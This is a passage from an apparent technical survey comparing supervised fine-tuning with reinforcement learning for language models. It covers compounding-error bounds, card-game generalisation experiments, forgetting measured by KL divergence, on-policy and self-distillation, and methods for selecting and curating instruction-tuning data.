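With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the model would average one mistake per attempt if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. The bound allows 100 extra mistakes, which means failure at every step. Actual tasks can't be quite that bad, but if the first mistake makes every later step wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is still about 37 (the sum of 1 − 0.99^t over the 100 steps). A sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite gives 29.

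Now suppose that ε is the learner's error rate in situations it reaches itself. The bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The constant u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small. With u = 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 1 instead of 100. If nobody can repair the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. The two bounds also use different error rates, and 1% may be much harder to achieve in the situations the learner reaches than in those the expert reaches.

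Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), which trains the learner on situations it reaches itself. The learner first learns to imitate recordings of the expert. It then performs the task, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. This cycle repeats many times.

In a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The mismatch does occur, as in the earlier example of an answer that starts with "Sydney". But the bound's numbers apply poorly to text, because the bound counts every departure from the expert and most departures in text are harmless. A model that writes "The capital is Canberra" instead of "Canberra", for example, has made no mistake. A model can also correct an error a few lines later, which keeps u small. The mismatch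 is most worrying for long chains of reasoning and tasks with many actions, where T runs to thousands of tokens and one false step can ruin the result. The bound describes a worst case, so experiments are needed to find out whether language models do badly after imitation.

### A card game with changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment behind this view, and the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became its slogan. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks.

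In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, as the prompt explains, and every hand contains at least one of them. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and is tested with relative ones such as "left". Each task has a version in plain text and a version with images.

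Chu and colleagues first gave the model some supervised fine-tuning (SFT). From that checkpoint they continued training with either more SFT on expert answers or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The reinforcement learning used PPO, with a program that checked each answer, and the model could then try again. The table shows the percentage of hands solved in the card game and of correct steps in navigation under the changed rules.

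| Task under new rules | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Further SFT lowered every score, while RL raised them all. The researchers also changed how the tasks looked but kept the rules the same. When models trained on black cards were tested on red ones, RL raised the success rate from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. When models trained on New York routes were tested on routes in several cities, RL raised navigation success from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

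Under the original rules, both methods generally improved performance. The exception was the card game with images, where SFT never got much above 30%, even in ten extra runs that varied the learning rate and which parts of the model were frozen.

The slogan is broader than these results support. RL's gains in the card game were only three or four points, and they depended on letting the model retry. The gain was 6.0 points with ten attempts per hand and 0.5 with one. The SFT models had trained on single correct answers. The researchers also tried SFT on records that included errors and the checker's replies, but the model still failed under the new rules. They concluded that the problem was SFT itself rather than the data, a claim that later work disputes.

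Chu and colleagues also found that RL needed SFT first. When they applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the checker couldn't extract an answer to reward. A little SFT fixed the format, but RL could not repair a checkpoint that too much SFT had already overfit to the training rules. The need for SFT depends on the base model, and the researchers note that DeepSeek's work on R1 suggests a stronger one can do without it.

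### Why learning from one's own outputs disturbs a model less

The second claim is about forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with SFT and with RL under different settings. They then compared each method's best trade-offs between skill at the new task and scores on unrelated benchmarks, such as tests of general knowledge and programming.

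As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on old tasks hardly changed. The SFT models lost old abilities as they improved, and this trade-off was sharpest in mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on the chemistry questions.

To find the cause, the researchers looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whichever method is used. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

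$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the fine-tuned model gives less probability to answers that were likely under the original. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks.

Most of the evidence comes from a toy problem, because gathering it requires hundreds of training runs. A small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so all five even digits are correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had also learned to classify. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods, while the distance the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language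 models, KL divergence explained 71%.

The toy problem also shows why RL stays close to the starting model. Suppose the network gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. RL rewards any even answer equally, so it can keep the proportions among them and end at 20% each. SFT on demonstrations that always answer "0" must move all the probability to that one digit. Both networks are perfectly accurate, but the divergence of the new distribution from the old is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 after RL and −ln 0.18 = 1.71 after SFT. This is the divergence with the two models swapped, which the researchers use in their proof and which explained 93% of the variation in forgetting. They prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the accurate model closest to the starting one under idealised conditions, which real neural networks don't strictly meet.

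RL differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own outputs and trains against wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Method | Whose answers it trains on | Pushes down wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a form of RL | The model's own | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model's own | No | Low |
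| SimPO | Other models' | Yes | High |
| SFT | Other models' | No | High |

The amount of forgetting depended on the source of the answers. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model has just written, so "SFT against RL" is a misleading name for the contrast. In the toy problem, SFT on demonstrations chosen to be as close as possible to the original network's own answers caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL.

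The size of the gap in the language models is less certain. The mathematics demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that reasons in a very different style, so the small Qwen model had to learn that style as well as the mathematics. The SFT runs also used learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, while OpenAI used less than 10⁻⁵ for most of InstructGPT's supervised training. Lower rates might have caused less forgetting.

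### Replies that change the demonstrations

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated Chu and colleagues' card game in text and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They saw the same collapse, then tested what the models had learned. In one version of Sokoban, the prompt told the model to use numbers for its moves, but the scoring accepted only the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The models succeeded about 90% of the time, which showed that they could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instructions. Because the instructions had never varied in training, the models had been able to do well without using them.

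The researchers remedied this by varying the instructions. In each Sokoban example, they replaced the four commands with random words and explained the new words in the prompt. Success with unfamiliar commands rose from 0% to between 84% and 92%. For the card game, they tried varying the values of the face cards, using demonstrations with a written chain of thought, and doing both. The table gives the percentage of hands that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved, in that order.

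| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT, chain of thought | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 26 / 18 |
| SFT, both | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 29 / 23 |
| RL | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 22 / 37 |

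Lin, Sang and colleagues say varied prompts resolved the failure that Chu and colleagues reported, but their table only partly supports this. In the fourth column, which covers the rule change from the original experiment, nearly all the improvement came from chain of thought. Varied prompts alone barely helped, because the model also had to calculate with numbers above 10 that it had never practised.

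The source of the chains of thought weakens the reply somewhat. They came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same game, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. So SFT did as well as RL by copying a model that had already been through RL, much as in the toy experiment on forgetting. The RL baseline was also weak in places. In Sokoban, the Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of puzzles even under the training rules, which suggests that the run failed to learn the task. The researchers list one learning rate for each method, and they picked the reported checkpoints by their average score on the test conditions.

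*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes a related proposal, to narrow the gap in vision-language models by filtering the training data.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspect that many experimenters stop training too early. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. On programming, science and instruction-following tests, scores fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting point. Answers grew very long during the dip and shortened as scores recovered.

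| Qwen3-14B | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Exact instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| 20,480 examples, 1 epoch | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 examples, 8 epochs | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 examples, 8 epochs | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

The second and third rows used about the same amount of computation, but eight passes over a small set did better than one pass over a large one. The last row shows the effect of training on worse data, in this case a public collection of shorter solutions of uneven quality. Someone who trained only on NuminaMath, or for only one epoch, could easily have concluded that SFT on mathematics damages other skills.

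The recovery didn't happen everywhere. InternLM2.5-20B ended below its starting score on following exact instructions, and small models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits. Long reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, after reasoning that the purpose was educational. These results compare the models with their base versions on ordinary benchmarks, so they show that SFT can generalise, but not that it does so as well as RL.

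### A reply that changes the loss

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, keep the demonstrations and change the objective. They start by rewriting the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled its own answers y and earned a reward for them:

$$\nabla L_{SFT} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

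Seen this way, SFT is a kind of RL that rewards only an exact copy of the demonstration y*, and rewards it more the less likely the model was to write it. Wu and colleagues blame this weighting for poor generalisation. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability:

$$L_{DFT} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(p_t\big)\,\log p_t, \qquad p_t = \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

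The "sg", for stop-gradient, means that the software treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient.

The effect is easy to see in the earlier example about Canberra. The gradient on the correct token's logit changes from p − 1 to p(p − 1). For "Canberra" it goes from −0.50 to −0.25, for the full stop from −0.20 to −0.16, and for the end-of-turn token from −0.75 to −0.19. The end-of-turn token no longer dominates. A token with a probability of 1% goes from −0.99 to about −0.01 and has almost no influence. DFT therefore mostly ignores what the model finds very surprising. (Wu and colleagues say the weighting in ordinary SFT makes gradients excessively large, but this seems overstated. The division by π cancels the rarity of sampling y*, and the push on a logit never exceeds 1.)

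They trained five models on 100,000 NuminaMath examples and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9 before training, 18.0 after SFT and 31.6 after DFT. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.0, 6.3 and 11.0. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The formula gives reason to expect this drop, because the model assigns low probability to the tokens of a fact it hasn't learned.

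In another test, Wu and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write its own solutions and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Ordinary SFT on these gave an average score of 24.0, and DFT gave 35.4. GRPO, which trains on newly generated answers throughout, reached 32.0.

These gains are large, but they don't directly address Chu and colleagues' result, since the tasks involve no change of rules. The main test used the same fixed learning rate for SFT and DFT on each model. The best rate may well differ between the two losses, so ordinary SFT might have done better with its own learning-rate search. NuminaMath is also the dataset that made Ren and colleagues' models worse, so giving less weight to surprising tokens may help mainly when many of the demonstrations are poor.

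### On-policy distillation

Some developers combine the two approaches. The model writes its own answers, as in RL, but a stronger teacher model grades every token, so the feedback is as detailed as in SFT. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* introduces the method with the observation that small models with good training often beat larger general ones in their own field. One training step works as follows:

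1. The student model receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads that answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token. It writes nothing itself.
3. The software subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from that of the student's. A large positive difference marks a token that the teacher considers a mistake.
4. An update to the student's weights makes such tokens less likely.

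The difference in step 3, averaged over the student's own outputs, is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Suppose the student begins its answer about Australia with "Sydney", which had a probability of 0.1 under the student and 0.001 under the teacher. The difference is ln 100, or about 4.6, a heavy penalty. If the student begins with "The", at 0.3 under the student and 0.4 under the teacher, the difference is about −0.29, which mildly encourages that word. Ordinary SFT on the demonstration "Canberra" would have pushed "The" down harder than "Sydney". The procedure resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert that gives feedback on situations the learner reached.

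Each step of on-policy distillation takes more compute than a step of SFT. The usual estimate, which Chu and colleagues also use, is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and running a model takes two. With a teacher the same size as the student, on-policy distillation therefore needs roughly ten operations where SFT needs six, and a larger teacher adds more. Generation is also slow because the student writes one token at a time.

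The method seems to need much less computation than RL, though the reported savings vary. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a student reached 70% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU hours, and that the method matched RL with about a tenth of the computation. The same article's headline gives a 30-fold cut in cost, and a blog post, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), puts the saving over RL at 50 to 100 times. These figures can't all describe the same comparison. The saving depends on the baseline and on whether training the teacher is counted.

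Distillation also needs a suitable teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already met in its training, not just a higher score. On long tasks the token-by-token signal can be brittle, according to the same blog post. The method can pass on habits as well as skills. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a run on a single eight-chip machine in which a Qwen3.5 model learned to reason more briefly and kept its performance, without any reward for correct answers.

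### Self-distillation

A developer who has demonstrations but no stronger teacher can use the model as its own teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). One copy of the model, the student, receives only the question and generates an answer. Another copy, the teacher, receives both the question and the demonstration, and scores each token of the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

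The teacher is given the demonstration but still writes in the model's own style, so the student can learn the content without adopting the demonstration's style. URIAL, the prompting method that made base models answer like assistants, relied on the same ability to learn from examples in a prompt. SDFT makes the effect permanent by training it into the weights. Presumably SDFT works only if the model can make good use of a demonstration in its prompt, which a weak model often can't.

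Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that SDFT gave higher accuracy than SFT and much less forgetting across several tasks that taught new skills and knowledge. One model also learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes SDFT from two related methods. In OPSD, the teacher copy receives the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and in SDPO it receives feedback from the environment, such as an error message from a program.

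### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The experiments on both sides differ in most of the ways that could affect the result.

| Experiment | Task | Source of the demonstrations | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Card game, navigation | Expert solutions | Search for SFT and RL on the card game with images |
| *RL's Razor* | Mathematics, chemistry, tools | Mostly DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o | Five for SFT, five for RL |
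| Lin, Sang and colleagues | Same card game, Sokoban | Search programs, an RL-trained model | One for each method |
| Ren and colleagues | Mathematics | Qwen3-32B | Several for SFT |
| Wu and colleagues | Mathematics, code | Public datasets | One per model, shared by SFT and DFT |

Of the three replies, only the one by Lin, Sang and colleagues repeated a task from the original experiment, and they tuned less than Chu and colleagues did.

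A fair comparison of SFT and RL would start every method from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts. The compute total should include sampling answers during RL and producing the demonstrations for SFT, including any RL used to train the model that wrote them. Each method needs its own search over learning rates, wide enough that the best value isn't at the edge, and a separate set of problems for choosing checkpoints. Even then, the methods would learn from different information, since SFT receives worked solutions and RL receives only a grade for each attempt.

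The most useful comparison would vary only the source of the training answers. One group of models would train on correct answers from an outside model, a second on correct answers that the starting model wrote once before training, and a third on correct answers that the model keeps writing as it learns. All three would use the ordinary SFT loss. *RL's Razor* compared the first and third groups and found that the third forgot less. If the second also forgot little, developers could get most of that benefit by sampling from their own model once and then running ordinary SFT. Wu and colleagues' figures of 24.0 for that approach and 32.0 for GRPO suggest that it would still be less accurate on the new task, though part of the gap may arise because GRPO also learns from wrong answers.

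## Which examples to choose

All three views depend on good demonstrations. Developers have to choose which examples to use, whether they are assembling a thousand or filtering millions. LIMA often picked examples by hand, which is hard to scale up, so other researchers have tried to automate the choice. Many of their methods do no better than picking examples at random.

### A curation pipeline

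A developer who builds a dataset from existing sources would typically work through these steps:

1. Collect far more examples than needed. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, built a pool of 5.8 million by taking the datasets behind Ai2's Tülu 2 model at full size. Such pools are often lopsided, and most of theirs came from just two collections.
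2. Remove duplicates and test questions. Exact copies are easy to find, but overlap with a benchmark is easy to miss. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, had to drop the HellaSwag benchmark because LIMA's training set contains some of its examples.
3. Score the remaining examples for quality, using a model judge, a formula or a simple rule such as length.
4. Spread the selection over topics, either by taking some examples from each topic or by skipping any that closely resemble one already chosen.
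5. Read a sample by hand. A few hundred examples should be enough to reveal a systematic fault, such as answers that stop in mid-sentence.

Most of the research concerns the third and fourth steps.

### Scores from a model judge

Many answers in Stanford's Alpaca dataset are wrong or irrelevant. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 examples from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, and GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of models trained on all of Alpaca or on 9,000 random examples. People also preferred the larger model's answers to those of its full-data counterpart, though less decisively, with 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses on 160 prompts.

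The benefit seems to come from removing bad examples rather than from having fewer. When Chen and colleagues trained on only 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples, the models did worse than with all 9,229. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.9 after training on the full dataset, 38.8 after training on the selected examples and 36.9 after training on the random ones. On the other three benchmarks, it scored less than a point higher with the selected examples than with the full dataset.

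Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, tried this kind of scoring on a better pool of 300,000 examples from the training sets of leading open models. This time it did slightly worse than random selection, though they could afford to score only 50,000 of the examples. They also found that ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar scores when it rates them one at a time, which makes it hard to pick out the best.

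### Complexity, quality and diversity

For their own method, DEITA, Liu and colleagues started with 2,000 examples. They had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times to make it more complex, then rank and score all six versions together. ChatGPT did the same with the responses, improving them at each step. Liu and colleagues then trained two small models to predict the scores, so they could score the whole pool without ChatGPT.

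DEITA multiplies each example's complexity score by its quality score and sorts the pool by the result. It then works down the list, adding an example only if its similarity to every example already chosen is below 0.9. (The paper calls this measure a distance, but the rule makes sense only for a similarity.)

Suppose a developer wants three of these five examples:

| Example | Complexity × quality | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Similarity to D |
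|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Sort names in Python | 5 × 5 = 25 | – | – | – | – |
| B: Sort dates in Python | 4 × 6 = 24 | 0.95 | – | – | – |
| C: Find the earliest date in Python | 4 × 5 = 20 | 0.85 | 0.92 | – | – |
| D: Write a letter of condolence | 3 × 6 = 18 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | – |
| E: Explain how a mortgage works | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

By score alone, the developer would choose A, B and C, all about Python. With a threshold of 0.9, A goes in first and B is left out because it is too similar to A. C is also too similar to B, but B is not in the set, so C goes in, and D completes the set. A stricter threshold of 0.8 would also exclude C and give A, D and E, the most varied set but the one with the lowest total score. The procedure is greedy, meaning it never revisits a choice.

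On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 6.46 after training on 6,000 examples chosen by DEITA and 5.84 after training on 6,000 random ones. Training on 3,000 of DEITA's choices worked about as well as training on the whole pool it chose from, and scores eventually fell with more examples. LIMA's 1,000 examples gave 4.29, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because MT-Bench tests conversations with several turns and LIMA's training set has none.

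The elaborate scoring may not be necessary. In a weaker pool of 100,000 examples, choosing by the quality score alone gave 5.67, and taking the longest responses gave 5.65. The paper reports two results for random choice from this pool, 4.93 in one comparison and 4.34 in another. Either the set-up differed or chance can move a score by half a point, so small differences are weak evidence.

### Similarity to a target task

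A judge gives an example the same score whatever the developer wants the model to learn. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start instead from a few examples of the target task and look for training data that should lower the loss on them. If one training step uses example z with learning rate η, the loss on a target example z′ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell(z') \cdot \nabla \ell(z)$$

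The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Training on z then improves the model's predictions on z′ too.

Full gradients have billions of entries, so LESS trains a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the pool, computes gradients for the adapter only and compresses each to 8,192 numbers. It compares the gradients' directions and ignores their size, because otherwise it would favour short responses, which tend to have larger average gradients.

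Xia, Malladi and colleagues used their method, LESS, to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of three benchmarks, then trained three base models on each selection. Models trained on the chosen data scored higher than those trained on random data in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and higher than those trained on the full dataset in five. When the target was a reading question in Bengali, LESS chose an English question of the same kind, while simpler methods chose Bengali text from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech.

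One of those simpler methods compares representations, the vectors a model computes as it reads a text. It did worse than random choice in the LESS experiments, but Ivison and colleagues found that a version called RDS+ did better than random choice. This may be because RDS+ takes a weighted average over all the tokens, while the earlier version used only the last token's vector.

Ivison and colleagues used several methods to choose 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, then trained Llama 2 7B on them. The table gives the average scores.

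| Method | Choosing from 200,000 | Choosing from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too expensive to run |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| IFD, which compares the loss on an answer with and without its question | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest loss under the base model | 34.2 | 30.4 |

A larger pool helps only if the method can find the good examples in it. Liu and colleagues also found that choosing the examples with the highest loss did far worse than random choice, even though those examples might seem to offer the most to learn. Most of the high-loss examples had very short responses.

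The advantage of RDS+ varied by task. With the larger pool, it doubled the score on school maths problems, from about 17 to 34, but gained less than three points over either kind of random choice on MMLU. RDS+ probably helps most when only a small part of the pool is relevant to the task.

When Ivison and colleagues selected a single dataset for all seven tests, training on 326,000 examples picked by RDS+ worked about as well as training on the entire pool. It also scored higher than training on Tülu 2's human-curated mixture, by 50.9 to 49.5. Scoring millions of examples takes a lot of computation, and the researchers estimate that this is worthwhile only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more. Each RDS+ score comes from a single training run.

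The method depends on having suitable target examples. For the results above, these came from the same benchmarks as the tests. With questions from another benchmark, Arena Hard, as the target examples, the average hardly changed on the Tülu 2 pool but fell to 67.3 on the newer Tülu 3 pool, far below the 74.7 for random choice. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports a newer method that beats RDS+ by 0.66 to 1.54 points when choosing 70,000 or 100,000 examples from 2 million.

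### The longest responses

Zhao and colleagues tried a much simpler rule and trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca. GPT-4 preferred this model in 46.3% of comparisons with a model trained on LIMA's examples, and preferred the LIMA-trained model in 28.3%. The model trained on long responses also beat models trained on the full Alpaca dataset and on the 1,000 examples with the highest ChatGPT scores. ChatGPT had given most of the long responses a score of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have excluded them.

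Choosing the longest examples doesn't always give the best results. With Llama-2-13B, LIMA's examples did better than the longest ones on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a model. The highest-scoring examples from Evol-Instruct, a collection of more complex instructions, also did better on that benchmark than the longest examples from the same collection.

GPT-4, which judged the answers, tends to favour long ones, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether this explained their results. They forced the competing models to keep writing until their answers were about as long, and the model trained on long responses still won. This is a weak test, because forcing a model past its natural ending is likely to make the answer worse. In a better test, they used prompts to bring the models' answers to similar lengths, and the same model won again. People told to ignore length also preferred it to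 the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgements. GPT-4's bias may have enlarged the margins, but it probably doesn't account for all of the gain.

Rewriting the examples helped more than selecting them. GPT-3.5 criticised each of the 1,000 long responses and wrote a better version. Training on the rewritten responses raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 3.16% to 6.00%, even though the model's answers became slightly shorter. A developer with a small dataset may gain more from improving its answers than from searching for better examples.

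### Random choice at larger scale

Researchers had tested most early selection methods on pools of at most a few hundred thousand examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied LESS, IFD and four other methods to OpenHermes, which has over a million examples, and to 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. They chose 10,000 examples with each method and compared the results with five random draws of the same size. They also tried grouping the pool by topic and taking the longest examples from each group. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, maths, programming, knowledge and following exact instructions, none of which relies on a model's preferences.

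| Training data | Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B, WildChat | Qwen2 7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 | 52.8–54.4 | 58.5–59.6 |
| Six selection methods | 47.6–53.5 | 54.0–59.6 | 51.2–54.6 | 53.8–60.5 |
| Longest in each topic group | 56.2 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Whole pool | 57.2 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

No method beat the best random draw by as much as one point, and several did worse than the worst draw. Choosing examples by length helped Llama 3 on both pools but made no clear difference for Qwen2. These tests have no judge that could favour long answers, so the Llama results are further evidence that length bias isn't the whole explanation.

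Random choice probably does well because it preserves the pool's variety. When Xia, Yu and colleagues changed four of the methods to select examples from every topic group, scores rose in six of eight cases, by up to five points. But the improved methods still did no better than random choice.

LESS is designed to find data for a particular task, but the researchers gave it a random sample of the pool as its target, so the comparison wasn't an entirely fair test of it. They also left out methods that use an outside judge, because scoring so many examples would cost too much. Ivison and colleagues didn't test AlpaGasus or DEITA either, so we don't know whether those two would also fail at large scale, as other methods did.

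### Matching the teacher to the student

When a model writes the demonstrations, the developer also has to choose the model. The strongest one available is not always the best teacher, since weaker models produced better students in several cases in recent experiments.

In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), researchers trained student models on different teachers' answers to identical prompts. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark CL-bench, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of any student. A mid-ranked teacher produced the best student, at 22.8. The students reasoned at about the same length as their teachers, so they may have copied habits that suit a stronger model better.

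*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared teachers on a common set of command-line tasks, using 8,100 successful attempts from each. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the fewest tasks on its own but produced the strongest students at both sizes tested. Wrong answers can't explain why the stronger teachers produced weaker students, because all the attempts were successful. DeepSeek-V3.2 was still the best teacher after the researchers removed attempts that contained error messages, so practice at recovering from errors wasn't the reason either.

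The strongest teacher sometimes produces the best student. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared QwQ-32B with two versions of DeepSeek-R1 as teachers on the same prompts, and the newer R1, the strongest of the three, produced the best student. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) tested nine teachers with Qwen2.5 students of three sizes on mathematics and found that more accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students.

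The kind of answer a teacher writes may explain part of this. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that wrote out its reasoning usually produced better students than a 32-billion-parameter teacher that didn't, even though the small teacher scored 27.5% on the AMC mathematics contest and the large one scored 42.5%. Among teachers that did write out their reasoning, increasing size brought diminishing returns. A teacher's strength may therefore matter most when the candidate teachers write similar kinds of answers, as the two versions of R1 presumably do.

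Another option is to choose answers that suit the student model. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes GRAPE, a method that selects existing responses separately for each base model. One model averaged 35.9 when trained on 350,400 selected examples, compared with 33.2 when trained on all 1.58 million. This supports fitting the data to the student, but a comparison with the whole pool can't show whether well-fitting answers work better than those of the strongest teacher.

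One natural measure of how well an answer fits a student is the probability the student assigns to it before training. The experiments on forgetting offer some support for this measure, since training a model on its own correct answers disturbed its other abilities less. But the most likely answer can't always be the best one to train on, because a student learns almost nothing from tokens it already predicts with near certainty. A useful answer probably has a familiar style but includes some steps the student would have missed.

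A direct test would be to train copies of one student on the same prompts, giving one copy the correct answers to which the student assigns the highest probability and another the strongest teacher's correct answers. Developers who only need to pick a teacher can run a smaller trial, with about a thousand answers from each candidate.

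## Whether a rising validation loss matters

After choosing a small set of examples, a developer has to decide how many times to train on it. The usual rule is to stop when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise. With a thousand demonstrations, that can happen after an epoch or two. The InstructGPT and LIMA teams both deliberately trained well past that point.

InstructGPT's supervised models had their lowest validation loss after one epoch. Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 anyway, because more epochs raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. They chose their final models by reward-model score because they found it predicted people's preferences better than validation loss did.

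LIMA reported an odder result. As training continued, the model got worse at predicting 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, as measured by perplexity, but ChatGPTgave higher grades to the answers it wrote. This left Zhou and colleagues without an automatic way to tell when to stop training, so they picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

The grading may have exaggerated the improvement. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on data from the same group of contractors who wrote the demonstrations. ChatGPT, when used as a grader, was told to give the top mark only to well-organised answers, which a model will surely produce after many passes over LIMA's examples. But later researchers found the same divergence between validation loss and performance on tests with right and wrong answers, so lenient grading can't fully explain it.

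### How the loss can rise while answers improve

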